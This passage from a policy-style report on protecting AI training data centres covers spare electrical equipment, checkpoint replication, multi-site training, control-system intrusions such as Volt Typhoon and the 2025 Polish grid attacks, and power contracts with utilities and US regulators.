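| Asset lost | Computing lost (MW) | Delivery time | Score (MW-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformer, average wait | 100 | 128 weeks | 89,600 |
| One transformer, longest wait | 100 | 4 years | 146,000 |
| Campus switchgear, if beyond repair | 300 | 44 weeks | 92,400 |

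If replacements take the average time to arrive, losing the switchgear does more harm than losing the transformer, because the whole campus depends on the switchgear. The 44-week average covers many kinds of switchgear, and high-voltage equipment may take longer. An operator that buys a spare transformer but no spare circuit breakers has therefore covered only part of the risk.

A spare transformer for this campus is almost certainly worth its price. Losing 100 MW would idle about 76,000 chips and cost $3.7 million a day. If each of the three transformers has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a spare shortens the outage from 896 days to 15, the spare saves an expected $97 million a year. The real figure is lower, because an operator facing such a long wait would find some way to reroute power or move the chips. Even a tenth of that saving would probably pay for a transformer within a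 few years, although prices have risen 77% since 2019.

Several owners can share spare transformers, as US utilities do through companies such as Grid Assurance. Suppose 20 campuses have three transformers each, with the same 1% failure rate, and each spare they use takes 128 weeks to replace.

| Arrangement | Spares in total | Chance that a failed transformer finds no spare |
|---|---|---|
| Each campus owns one | 20 | 7% |
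| All campuses share five | 5 | 2% |

The pool does better with a quarter as many spares because the campuses seldom need one at the same time. But the transformers must be interchangeable, with the same voltages and connections, and moving a shared spare by heavy transport may take weeks. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but an attacker could damage six transformers in one week. That would use up the pool's spares, and the last owner in the queue would wait as long as if it had never joined.

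Chips are harder to stock. Keeping 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster in reserve costs about $11 million a year at the earlier estimate of $11,250 per chip. That reserve covers daily breakdowns, but a fire in one of ten compartments would destroy 10,000 chips, ten times the number in reserve.

Waits for electrical equipment may not shorten soon. Data centres could account for up to 40% of the US electrical equipment market by 2030, compared with less than 2% in 2020, according to a Wood Mackenzie forecast in Energy Central. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that only two US plants can build the large transformers needed for defence-critical data centres. An operator can reserve factory slots early, but its competitors can do the same. The report proposes a national reserve of key grid components.

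### Copies and computing power elsewhere

Storing a 130-terabyte checkpoint (100 times the size of Solar Open's) at another site costs $2,600 a month, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte. Sending a new copy every day takes a steady 12 gigabits per second. Sending one every hour takes about 290 gigabits per second but cuts the maximum loss from a day's work ($4.8 million) to roughly an hour's ($200,000).

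The operator should also keep several older checkpoints, because a corrupted checkpoint can overwrite a good one. At least one copy should be out of reach of anyone who gains control of the main site's computers.

A copy preserves the work, but the operator still needs chips to continue it. Reserving 20,000 idle chips at another site would cost $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour and would let the run continue at about a fifth of its normal speed. It makes more sense to use those chips for research or less urgent jobs that can be stopped in an emergency. The operator then mainly loses the work those jobs would have done during the emergency. A company that rents computing power can try to negotiate priority access to chips in an emergency with a cloud provider, but the provider's other customers may want the same chips after a regional disaster.

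Doug Madory of Infoblox told Stokel-Walker that cloud companies already offer ways to spread work across regions, but many customers don't use them because of the cost and technical difficulty. Customers who spread their work can keep operating through a strike with little disruption. TechRadar reports that Sberbank, a large Russian bank, confirmed an attack on its data centre in Balakovo and said all its services were running normally.

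### Training one model across several sites

An operator can also train one model across two or more sites from the start. If one site is destroyed, training continues on the remaining chips, and the operator doesn't need to find new ones.

Network bandwidth is the first obstacle. Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model together, each running its own replicas. If each gradient value is 2 bytes, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, every step. Sending this in 2 seconds of a 20-second step requires 8 terabits per second in each direction. Distance matters less, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds.

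Methods that exchange updates less often need far less network capacity. If the sites work independently for 100 steps and spread the exchange over the next 2,000 seconds, 8 gigabits per second is enough, a thousandth of the original figure. But the two versions of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more steps to reach the same quality. If a 90-day run on 100,000 chips needs 5% more steps, the extra 4.5 days cost about $22 million. That is much less than the cost of a second cluster, but more than the cost of a daily checkpoint copy.

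Splitting the chips doesn't reduce the expected damage. Suppose every site has a 1% chance of destruction over its life.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing all chips | Chance of losing half | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 0% | 1% of the chips |
| Two half-size sites | 0.01% | 1.98% | 1% of the chips |

An operator that splits its compute equally between two sites trades a small chance of losing everything for a larger chance of losing half. A company that could not survive losing all its compute should accept that trade. It also has to pay for two sets of guards and, if the sites are square, about 40% more fence. The benefit shrinks if one storm, grid failure or military campaign can reach both sites.

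Dispersing data centres makes a training run safer only if the run's own checkpoints and chips are spread across multiple sites. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to prioritise geographic dispersion, but a country can spread hundreds of data centres across its regions while each large training run still depends on one of them.

### Where private protection ends

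The right measures depend on the attacker. A vandal or lone attacker usually has one chance and limited means, so fences, alarms, guards and screens may be enough to prevent serious damage. If those measures fail, separated equipment and a spare transformer keep the loss small. A private company can do all of this, and it is cheap compared with the chips.

Organised saboteurs can strike several places at once, including lines and substations outside the campus, which makes it riskier to rely on a single spare or on two lines that run close together. Guards on the campus can't prevent an attack on a substation 20 kilometres away, and the operator has no right to fortify equipment that belongs to the utility.

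A state can use heavier weapons and attack again after repairs. Nets and screens may stop a small drone or catch fragments, but they won't stop a missile. Oleksandr Olshansky, whose Kyiv data centre burned down, told Stokel-Walker that no fire-suppression system is designed for a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone. He thinks real protection might require building deep underground, which he considers unrealistic. According to The Insider, Russia's recommendations call for bunkers and a coordination centre linking operators with the emergency services and the military. The proposed centre suggests that operators can't handle such attacks alone.

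Active air defence is a job for governments, and even they struggle with its cost. FedScoop reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said in November that one of the single-use drones his department deploys costs $40,000 to produce, which he considers too expensive to be workable. A US data centre operator couldn't lawfully use such a weapon. To limit damage from an attack by a state, it can mainly choose where to build and how much of its work to keep at other sites.

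## How can the controls of power and cooling be defended against intrusion?

An attacker can stop a training run remotely by breaking into the operational technology (OT) that controls the site's power and cooling. Such an intrusion may do less lasting damage than a fire, but it can affect every building on a campus at once.

### What the controllers do

Nearly every large machine on a campus has a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors, valves or breakers according to a stored program. In a UPS, the controller switches the load between the grid and the batteries. Generator controllers start the engines and synchronize them, and relays in the switchgear open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. Other controllers set the speed of the cooling pumps. A building management system collects readings from the cooling and ventilation equipment and sends back new settings,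 and similar software supervises the electrical equipment.

An intruder can cause losses just by changing settings. According to WilmerHale, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperature, so the affected stores had to throw away stock. AI chips without coolant would overheat much faster than a freezer warms up.

Shared controls can also cancel the benefit of having several machines. Losing one of the thirty UPS units on the hypothetical 300 MW campus scored 900 MW-days. If an intruder damaged all thirty through the same management software, and replacing them took the same 90 days, the score would be 300 × 90 = 27,000 MW-days, more than for losing the only checkpoint. If the intrusion left the units intact and staff could reload their settings in two days, the score would be 300 × 2 = 600 MW-days.

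### Why the controllers are exposed

Engineers designed many industrial protocols for closed networks, so a controller may obey any correctly formatted command without checking who sent it. Installing a security update can require shutting down the machine, so operators put it off. The switchgear and chillers in a new AI campus can stay in service for decades, and manufacturers may stop issuing updates long before the equipment wears out.

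Suppliers of generators, UPS units and chillers often keep a remote connection to their products so they can diagnose faults. Each connection is another way into the site. An intruder who steals a supplier's login details may be able to reach many of its customers.

If cameras, office computers and pump controllers share a network, an intruder who gets into a camera can try to reach the pumps. Keeping the control network completely isolated is hard because staff want temperature readings on their office computers and the grid operator wants data from the site. Simonovich and Beato, in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, add that part of any data centre has to connect to outside networks to provide its services.

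### Volt Typhoon: access kept for later

The best-known US warning concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI announced that the group had broken into the IT networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, in some cases keeping its access for at least five years. Because the group's choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, the agencies had high confidence that it was preparing to move from those networks into operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis or war. They did not report an outage. WilmerHale wrote in October 2026 that US agencies were still warning of such preparations by state-sponsored groups.

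The group mostly used stolen accounts and the administration tools already on its victims' computers, so malware detection software had little to find. A data centre operator facing such an intruder has to watch for unusual use of legitimate accounts. It also needs a way to isolate its control network when a crisis begins, because the intruder may have been inside for years.

### Poland, December 2025

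On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

The attackers damaged controllers at the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. The farms kept producing electricity, but the grid company could no longer monitor or control them as intended, according to a CISA alert quoted by CyberScoop. The Hacker News' *CERT Polska Details Coordinated Cyber Attacks on 30+ Wind and Solar Farms* (2026) reports that the intruders at the heat plant had been stealing data since March. Security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to run it.

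In August 2026 CERT Polska disclosed an attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Maintenance was under way, so the plant's staff blamed a contractor's mistake. They reset the controllers, reloaded the programs from backups and restarted the plant without interrupting customers' heat or electricity.

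Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruder remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have undone their work. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

The intruder had reached the heat plant through a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. A configuration error let any device on the network contact any other, so a breach at a wind farm also exposed the plant. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises companies that cannot control or check how such a network is set up to trust it no more than the internet. Data centre operators will need the same caution, because the proposed US reliability standards would require large sites to send operating data to the grid operator.

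Investigators do not fully agree on who was responsible, though the answer makes little difference to a data centre operator's choice of defences. CERT Polska linked the December attacks to a group that analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos named Sandworm, another Russian state group, with moderate confidence. In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). The Record reports that CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

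### Inventory, separate networks and vendor access

An operator cannot protect or restore a controller it does not know about, so it needs an inventory. Backing up the whole 300 MW campus with 2.5 MW diesel generators would take 120 of them. Together with the thirty UPS units, they would have at least 150 controllers, before counting those on pumps, chillers and relays. The inventory should record each device's software version, its connections and who can log in. Active network scans can crash old controllers, so engineers may have to build the inventory by listening to network traffic and walking through the plant.

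The operator can then divide the network so that each group of controllers exchanges only the messages it needs for its work. Giving each of the campus's three buildings separate controls would limit the effect of many intrusions to one building's 100 MW load.

Monitoring, however, requires connections between these groups. Simonovich and Beato recommend monitoring the power plant, backup power, cooling and door systems together, because this reveals serious anomalies sooner than watching each separately. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which supplies power equipment, so he has a commercial interest, but the argument is plausible. One-way gateways can allow this monitoring while protecting the control network, because their hardware lets readings out and nothing back in.

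The operator can keep suppliers' remote connections closed, opening one only for an agreed job and through a gateway that records the session. Each technician should have a personal account that requires a second proof of identity. Some remote-access accounts at the attacked Polish sites lacked this second check. A reliable record of contractors' work would also have helped staff at the smaller plant, who had a plausible but wrong explanation for the shutdown.

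### Manual operation and independent safety limits

If staff can no longer trust the controls, they may have to run the equipment by hand. They can do this for a few breakers and pumps, but not for 120 generators. At five minutes each, one person would need ten hours to start them all, and the campus's UPS lasts five minutes. A training site can stop more easily than a heating plant in winter, because it can save a checkpoint first. Its staff need to be able to do that, and keep the coolant flowing meanwhile, without the building management system.

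Simonovich and Beato suggest running on backup power at planned intervals, so that staff learn to recognise and manage unexpected interactions between systems. The operator should agree on the timing of these tests with the utility, because switching to backup power removes the site's load from the grid.

People react too slowly to save a machine that an intruder is driving beyond its limits, so independent safety devices must do it. A hard-wired switch can cut the fuel to an engine that spins too fast, or the power to racks whose coolant is too hot, regardless of the main controller's commands. These devices should not share a network or passwords with the controls they check, and changing their settings should require a visit to the machine.

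The drawback is that a false alarm, whether accidental or triggered by an intruder, stops the equipment. Stopping a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $200,000 an hour, far less than the billions of dollars that could be lost if the chips burn.

### Tested restoration

The smaller Polish plant shortened its outage because it had backups of its controllers' programs. An operator should keep these backups where an intruder on the control network cannot reach them. The operator also needs spare controllers, because an attack can leave a device unable to start, as happened to one at that plant. Copying logs to a separate server immediately preserves the evidence when staff reset a device. Staff should close all outside connections before they reload anything, or the intruder may attack the restored controllers again.

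Operators can learn how long restoration takes only by practicing it. Suppose a site has 200 controllers, each takes a technician 30 minutes to reload and test, and training cannot resume until all of them work. Ten technicians would finish the 100 hours of work in 10 hours, and a site with 100,000 chips would lose $2 million in computing. One technician at a time, working in shifts around the clock, would take more than four days, and the loss would be $20 million. Keeping enough trained people on call is cheap by comparison.

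### Checks on suppliers

Separate networks offer less protection if a flaw arrives inside the equipment or in an update. WilmerHale advises developers to trace where the hardware and software of power, cooling, control and security systems come from, and who programs and updates them. Developers should also establish during planning which systems could communicate with the outside, and with whom. These questions are easier to ask before signing a contract, but a company in a hurry may accept whatever equipment it can get.

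Suppliers can also leave equipment badly configured. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the attackers in Poland exploited default passwords. It says CISA's alert urges operators to change their default passwords immediately and to require installers and suppliers to change them in future.

Supplier checks cannot find every flaw, because even trustworthy manufacturers make mistakes and no operator can inspect the code of every pump. Buying the UPS units from two manufacturers would make it less likely that one flaw disables all thirty, but staff would have to maintain two systems and stock two sets of spares.

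### Which standards apply

Published standards describe most of these measures. NIST SP 800-82, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains how to secure operational technology without endangering the process it controls. IEC 62443, an international series of standards, calls for dividing a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and restricting the connections between zones. It has separate parts for owners, service companies and manufacturers. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

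A private US data centre generally follows both by choice, unless a contract or regulator requires them. The grid's CIP standards do not cover a data centre just because it uses a lot of power, though they might cover an on-site power plant that also feeds the grid. The three standards proposed for large computing loads cover modelling, operation and protection settings, but not defence against intruders.

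IEC 62443 is a voluntary standard, but an operator can make it binding on suppliers by requiring a specific security level in its purchase contracts. An outside assessor can then check whether the equipment meets that level.

### Can a tenant's computing jobs disturb the power supply?

Securing the controllers does not stop an attacker who rents computing power and runs jobs that make electricity demand swing. Ordinary training already causes such swings. Research published in 2026 examines whether someone could cause them deliberately, but most of the serious effects it reports occurred in simulations.

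*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who poses as many ordinary customers of a data centre that rents out its machines. With permission, the researchers ran coordinated jobs on a small part of a large supercomputer. At their laboratory about a kilometre away, the voltage swung by 0.2 volts, roughly a thousandth of normal mains voltage.

The main experiment used 20 servers with a combined peak of about 9 kW. The measured power was multiplied by more than 100,000 to represent a 1,000 MW data centre, and the result was fed into a simulated national grid. Software that shifted the timing of the jobs cut the swing in demand by 84%, from 199 to 31 MW (root mean square, a measure of a swing's average size). This scaling assumes that a vast number of servers would stay as well aligned as 20 in one laboratory.

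*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studies much faster swings in local power systems that rely heavily on solar panels and similar sources. Its hardware test included six GPUs, household appliances and a solar inverter, about 8 kW in all. The servers' power supplies absorbed much of the fast swing, but some distortion appeared on the supply side of the UPS. In a simulation of a 1 MW system with 90% of its power from such sources, 1,000 perfectly synchronized GPUs made the supply unstable. The simulated swing may be too large, because the formula for the GPUs' demand, as printed, falls below zero for part of each cycle, and real chips do not feed power back.

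In the same paper's simulation of the European grid, a disturbance affecting 2% of the load ends with 81% of the load disconnected. PJM's grid lost about 3,800 MW in July 2026, probably a few percent of its demand at the time, and did not collapse. The two grids and disturbances differ, but the comparison is a reason to treat the simulated collapse as a worst case.

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) bases all its stability results on simulation. The attacker has to tamper with the settings of solar inverters and also send an AI service requests that raise its power demand, because neither step alone made the small grid unstable. Both together could, but the simulation found a high-confidence risk at only 41 of the 7,200 minutes examined.

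The proposed defences combine software and electrical equipment. Alexakis and colleagues would require customers to declare training jobs, measure how much each job adds to the swing in power demand, and retime or restrict those that add most. In a simulated test, this measurement ranked all 3,455 servers causing the swing above the other 1,585. Ji and colleagues recommend monitoring for synchronised jobs, checking job schedulers for tampering, and adding batteries, capacitors and filters. They find that routine power readings are often too coarse to reveal fast swings, and that dedicated electrical sensors detect them much better. Yu and colleagues would concentrate monitoring on the periods of highest risk.

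### What carries over to a site with one trusted tenant

A site where one company trains its own models has no anonymous customers, so the main threat described in *Rented Oscillations* and *Bit2Watt* largely disappears. Whether the other findings apply depends on how the site gets its power and what else it does.

| Finding | Does it apply to a site with one trusted tenant? |
|---|---|
| A hostile customer makes demand swing (Alexakis and colleagues; Ji and colleagues) | No, unless an intruder gains control of the jobs |
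| Jobs in step cause large swings (Alexakis and colleagues) | Yes, during ordinary training |
| Retiming jobs reduces the swing (Alexakis and colleagues) | Only if the site runs several separate jobs |
| Fast swings destabilise a local supply (Ji and colleagues) | Perhaps, if most of its power comes through inverters |
| AI requests and altered inverter settings act together (Yu and colleagues) | Only if the site also serves users and an intruder reaches the inverters |

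Power demand normally swings more at a frontier site than at a rented one. In a model by Alexakis and colleagues, demand swings by 12% of its average at a data centre running many unrelated jobs, and by 58% at one running a single large training job. They use the same demand curve for a frontier site as for a rented site fully controlled by an attacker. The smoothing that a frontier operator needs for ordinary training therefore also limits what an intruder could do.

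Retiming helps little within a single synchronous run because no other job's peaks can fill the dips. It might help between sites. In a simulation of two large sites with one training job each, coordinating their timing cut voltage swings in the region between them by a median of 61%, while the sites kept 96.8% of their computing throughput. If the sites belonged to competitors, the owners would have to share information about their training runs to coordinate this way.

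The remaining risk at a single-tenant site comes from anyone who can change the job scheduler, the chips' power limits or the software that smooths power demand. These controls run on ordinary servers, so an inventory of industrial controllers would miss them, although they affect the power supply just as directly. An operator can give them the same protection as the generator controls and leave some of the smoothing to batteries that the scheduler cannot switch off.

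Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI company is a tenant, as with Anthropic at Colossus 1. The site's owner may control the power equipment while the tenant controls the jobs. Their contract should state how fast power demand may change, who may alter that limit, and who can order the jobs to stop.

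## What can an operator obtain from a utility it does not control?

An operator can contract with a utility and pay for protection outside its own site, such as a second line, stronger equipment or better warning, but only to the extent that the utility and its regulators agree. The contract does not give the operator authority over the utility, and public bodies decide who loses power first in a shortage.

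### Who decides what in the United States

A data centre is usually a retail customer of its local utility. The utility takes transmission service on the site's behalf, under a tariff that the regional grid operator administers. The data centre's operator can take that service directly only where state law or the utility allows it, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). The data centre operator's main contract is therefore with the utility, but other bodies make many of the decisions that affect the site's supply.

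| Body | What it decides | What it cannot do for an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | How to build, guard and repair its own lines and substations | Offer special terms that its regulators do not allow |
| State utility commission | Terms of retail service and who may sell electricity to whom | Set the terms of interstate transmission |
| Regional grid operator | How to run the transmission grid from minute to minute | Choose which retail customers lose power |
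| NERC | Reliability standards for the grid | Require protection for a substation just because one customer needs it |
| FERC | Interstate transmission terms; approval of NERC's standards | Set retail prices or decide where a data centre may stand |
| Department of Energy (DOE) | Temporary orders in an emergency | Guarantee a site's everyday supply |

Utility oversight works differently in some places. Memphis owns its utility, MLGW, so the city oversees it. Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, and FERC does not regulate wholesale sales on it, but NERC's standards and DOE's emergency orders still apply.

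The division between federal and state powers limited a plan that PJM proposed in 2026. PJM asked FERC to approve a scheme in which new sites of 50 MW or more would lose power before other customers in a shortage if they had not secured their own supply by June 2027. But PJM told Reuters that it had no authority to curtail individual sites and would depend on utilities and states to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*.

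FERC rejected the scheme on 9 October. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC found that some provisions "appear to dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", which is a matter for the states. FERC did accept a registry in which PJM will record each large site's location, supply and planned growth.

Under the decision, data centres could still be the first to lose power. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, FERC commissioner David Rosner wants state regulators to require that data centres without critical functions lose power before ordinary customers, once voluntary reductions have run out. A site that only trains models would have trouble arguing that its function is critical under such a rule.

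### Guards, secrets and the order of repairs

An operator cannot order a utility to guard a substation, because the substation is the utility's property. The CIP-014 standard requires guarding only for substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid. A utility that does more than the standard requires will usually want to recover the cost through its prices, and its regulator may ask why households should pay to protect one company's supply. The operator can offer to pay instead, but the utility may still refuse, for example because it does not want another company's guards near live equipment.

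The operator has no right to a list of the utility's weak points either. FERC restricts access to detailed information about grid vulnerabilities, and people who obtain it for a legitimate purpose must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under CIP-014, owners must also protect what they share with outside reviewers. These limits are sensible because telling every large customer which substations are critical would make it easier for attackers to find out.

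An operator can plan with much less information. It can ask how many days the utility would need to replace the transformers that serve the site, and whether any single event could cut both of the site's power lines. The utility substation's place in the earlier ranking for the 300 MW campus depended on an unknown repair time. The utility could settle it by providing that time, which would not reveal how anyone might damage the substation.

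After a widespread outage, utilities first repair the lines and substations that feed everything else. They then usually restore power to hospitals, water systems and emergency services before making the repairs that reconnect the most people. Regulators generally forbid undue preference among customers, so a utility cannot sell earlier restoration. An AI operator would find it difficult to justify special priority because a halted training run endangers nobody.

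A campus's size can also delay the return of its power. After a complete blackout, engineers restart a few power stations and add demand in small steps to keep the frequency steady. Suppose they limit each step to 5% of the generation already running. A campus that can only reconnect as a single 300 MW block has to wait until 6,000 MW is running, whereas one that can start with 20 MW needs only 400 MW. An operator can therefore improve its chances of getting power back early by designing the site to restart in stages and agreeing on those stages with the utility.

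Compensation is unlikely to cover an operator's losses if the utility restores power late. Utility tariffs commonly limit liability for outages, so an operator that loses $200,000 an hour on 100,000 idle chips will usually bear the loss itself.

### What emergency powers do

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets DOE order power stations to run and companies to deliver electricity during an emergency. In 2026, DOE used this authority to obtain electricity from data centres rather than to restore their supply.

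DOE issued at least six orders between January and October that let grid operators call on customers' backup generation. Five covered PJM, and one of the two issued in January covered Texas, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). In a typical order, that of 1 September, DOE announced that for a week PJM could direct backup generation to run as a last resort before declaring the highest level of energy emergency, or during one. At that level, grid operators cut off ordinary customers or are about to.

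Compliance is mandatory. PJM told its members that running the generators under one of these orders was "a requirement". However, the decision to call on a particular generator depends on whether it serves a critical reliability or backup need. An operator that wants to keep its generators in reserve should document that need before an emergency.

When a site runs its backup generators to help the grid, it burns fuel it may need in a later outage. Running for 12 hours on DOE's orders would reduce a 96-hour fuel store to 84 hours. That is a modest loss, provided that tankers can still get through. The benefit to other customers could be large, since T&D World reports an administration estimate that the country has more than 35,000 MW of unused backup generation.

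DOE has a second emergency authority under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which can involve a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack on critical grid equipment. DOE can then order grid companies to take protective measures for up to 15 days at a time. The authority exists to protect the grid as a whole and the supply to important defence facilities, and a private operator cannot invoke it.

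### What the utility can agree to

An operator can negotiate several kinds of protection with a utility before an emergency. It has the most bargaining power before it commits to a location, because in most places only one utility is allowed to serve it.

| Arrangement | Who must agree | Who pays | What remains shared upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed from a separate substation | Utility and grid operator; landowners and permitting authorities for a new line | Usually the operator | Transmission lines and power stations beyond both substations |
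| Operator-owned substation | Utility, which reviews its protection equipment | Operator | Incoming lines and the utility's nearest substation |
| Grid upgrades | Utility and grid operator; regulators approve how to divide the cost | Operator, sometimes with other customers | The upgraded equipment itself |
| Guards, walls or spares at a utility substation | Utility, and its regulator if other customers contribute | Usually the operator | Lines and equipment elsewhere |
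| Notice and direct communication | Utility and grid operator | Each side, with the operator often paying for equipment at its site | The control rooms that serve every customer |
| Joint exercises | Every participant | Each participant | Repair crews and spare parts |
| Interruptible service | Utility and grid operator, under terms that regulators approve | Operator pays for controls and accepts cuts | The whole supply |

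### Why two feeds are not twice as safe

A second feed protects against the failure of one line or substation. Its value depends on how much the two routes have in common.

Suppose a site has two feeds, each out of service 0.1% of the time because of its own faults. Both depend on the same upstream transmission equipment, which is out of service 0.02% of the time. With only one feed, the site would lack power for about 0.12% of the year. With both, it lacks power for slightly more than 0.02% of the year, or about 1.75 hours, because an upstream failure cuts both feeds together and, very rarely, both have faults of their own at once. Treating the feeds as independent and multiplying 0.12% by 0.12% would give an estimate of only 45 seconds a year.

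| Supply | Time without power in a year |
|---|---|
| One feed | 10.5 hours |
| Two feeds, wrongly treated as independent | 45 seconds |
| Two feeds with the shared upstream cause | 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Three feeds with the same shared cause | 1 hour 45 minutes |

The second feed removes most of the downtime, but the wrong calculation understates the remaining downtime by a factor of about 140. A third feed reduces downtime by only another half a minute. The operator would gain more from a route with a different upstream source.

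On these figures, the second feed saves nearly 9 hours a year, worth about $1.75 million for 100,000 chips, or $26 million over 15 years. At an assumed price of $2 million per kilometre, that would pay for 13 kilometres of line. A longer line would be hard to justify for training alone unless it also guarded against a rare outage lasting weeks.

Each line's capacity matters too, because either line alone leaves the 300 MW campus 85 MW short. If the lines came from different substations, losing either substation for ten days would leave a shortfall of 850 MW-days instead of 3,000. The operator should also ask for separate routes, since lines that share pylons or a trench can burn or fall together, though an attacker could still damage both routes.

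A second utility feed gives little protection against voltage dips. The Virginia faults lowered the voltage over a wide area, so the dip would probably have affected both feeds at a site with two local ones. The site would still have needed batteries or another fast-acting power source to keep its chips running.

### Owning the substation and paying for upgrades

An operator that owns the substation on its campus can decide how far apart to place the transformers, which spares to buy and how many guards to post. It can also repair the equipment without waiting for the utility to finish more urgent jobs. But it has to hire high-voltage specialists or a contractor who will work at night, and the utility has no duty to help it. An operator that instead builds the substation and hands it to the utility, as xAI agreed to do with part of one in Memphis, can negotiate for spares, barriers and response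 times in the transfer agreement.

The operator may pay for upstream equipment without gaining any control. Regulators distinguish direct assignment facilities, which serve one customer, from network upgrades, which strengthen the grid for everyone. If the cost of a network upgrade goes into general transmission prices, other customers pay part of it. In its June order on PJM, FERC proposed clearer cost agreements to prevent this, along with a limit of 60 to 90 days for the study that identifies the necessary work. Virginia has already told data centres to pay for their own dedicated grid infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware.

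Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes how the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, would divide the cost of upgrades. Other customers would cover up to $25 million for a site requesting 50 MW or more, and up to $500,000 per MW for a smaller one. A 300 MW campus that needed $80 million of upgrades would pay $55 million, spread over as much as 40 years. In New England, a data center operator that left early would owe an exit fee.

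A draft rule in Texas would also make developers commit, by requiring them to post financial security. If the project fails, the utility would deduct its costs and the developer would get back only 20% of the rest, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. A developer that posted $15 million would recover $2 million if the utility's costs were $5 million. A full refund would require five years of operation at the contracted peak demand. An operator could therefore find it expensive to keep a second location open as a fallback.

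Neither the SPP formula nor the Texas draft provides extra resilience. Utilities design upgrades to meet the grid's planning criteria, and a customer that wants thicker walls or a spare transformer has to request them separately. Equipment that steers power between lines, or adjusts a line's limit to the weather, can add capacity fairly quickly, within one to three years, according to industry comments that FERC cites. The added capacity may make a second feed possible sooner, but if it comes from running existing lines closer to their limits, the site gains no new route for its power.

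### Notice, information and exercises

Grid operators mostly want information from data centres. FERC was concerned that PJM's tariff did not require hourly demand forecasts, live measurements or permanent communication channels for large sites. FERC also suggested that PJM should be able to disconnect a large site remotely in an emergency, with the customer paying for the equipment.

This suggestion can be reconciled with FERC's later rejection of PJM's curtailment scheme. The June order concerned grid safety and companies that take transmission service, usually utilities, while the rejected scheme put obligations directly on retail customers and ranked them in a shortage of generation.

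An operator can use these talks to ask for information in return. It needs notice of maintenance on its lines, because a site with two feeds has no spare while one is out. It also needs a control-room contact who answers at night, a warning when power reserves are low, and the timing of the breakers that reconnect a faulty line. None of this requires the utility to disclose which substations are critical to the grid. The operator should also ask how the utility and the grid operator protect the data they hold about its site. PJM's new registry will contain details an attacker could use, and PJM had planned to share them with states.

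Joint exercises test whether the arrangements work. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), NERC envisages joint procedures for planned and emergency conditions in its May 2026 alert, and asks utilities to verify diagrams and boundaries of responsibility after a site is connected. Confusion about who may operate a breaker can waste hours in a real outage.

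The campus operator and its utility could rehearse a drop from 300 to 60 MW, followed by a return in stages. The operator would combine the test with planned maintenance to avoid an extra interruption. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an outage without switching anything off, costs far less but cannot reveal a breaker that sticks.

### Firm and interruptible service

Firm service means the grid operator plans enough lines and power stations to supply a customer at all times, though it can still cut that customer off in an emergency. Interruptible, or non-firm, service is available only when the grid has capacity to spare. A data center operator may accept it because it comes sooner or costs less.

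FERC developed several such services for PJM, at first for sites that share a grid connection with a power station. Morton (2026), in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, gives the example of a 1,000 MW site beside a 900 MW generator. The operator could choose to buy only 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan for only that much. This saves money but makes the site less resilient, because a control system has to limit what the site draws from the grid when its generator fails. The operator could add non-firm service as partial cover for the other 900 MW. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, that service would be available only when the transmission grid had room and was not in an emergency, so it might be unavailable when the site needed it.

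In June 2026, FERC told all six grid operators under its full jurisdiction to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Their answers, nearly all of which arrived in November, differ considerably. The table draws on Holland & Knight.

| Grid operator | Proposal that affects continuity of supply |
|---|---|
| PJM | An interim service until upgrades are ready, plus firm and non-firm services with a contracted limit |
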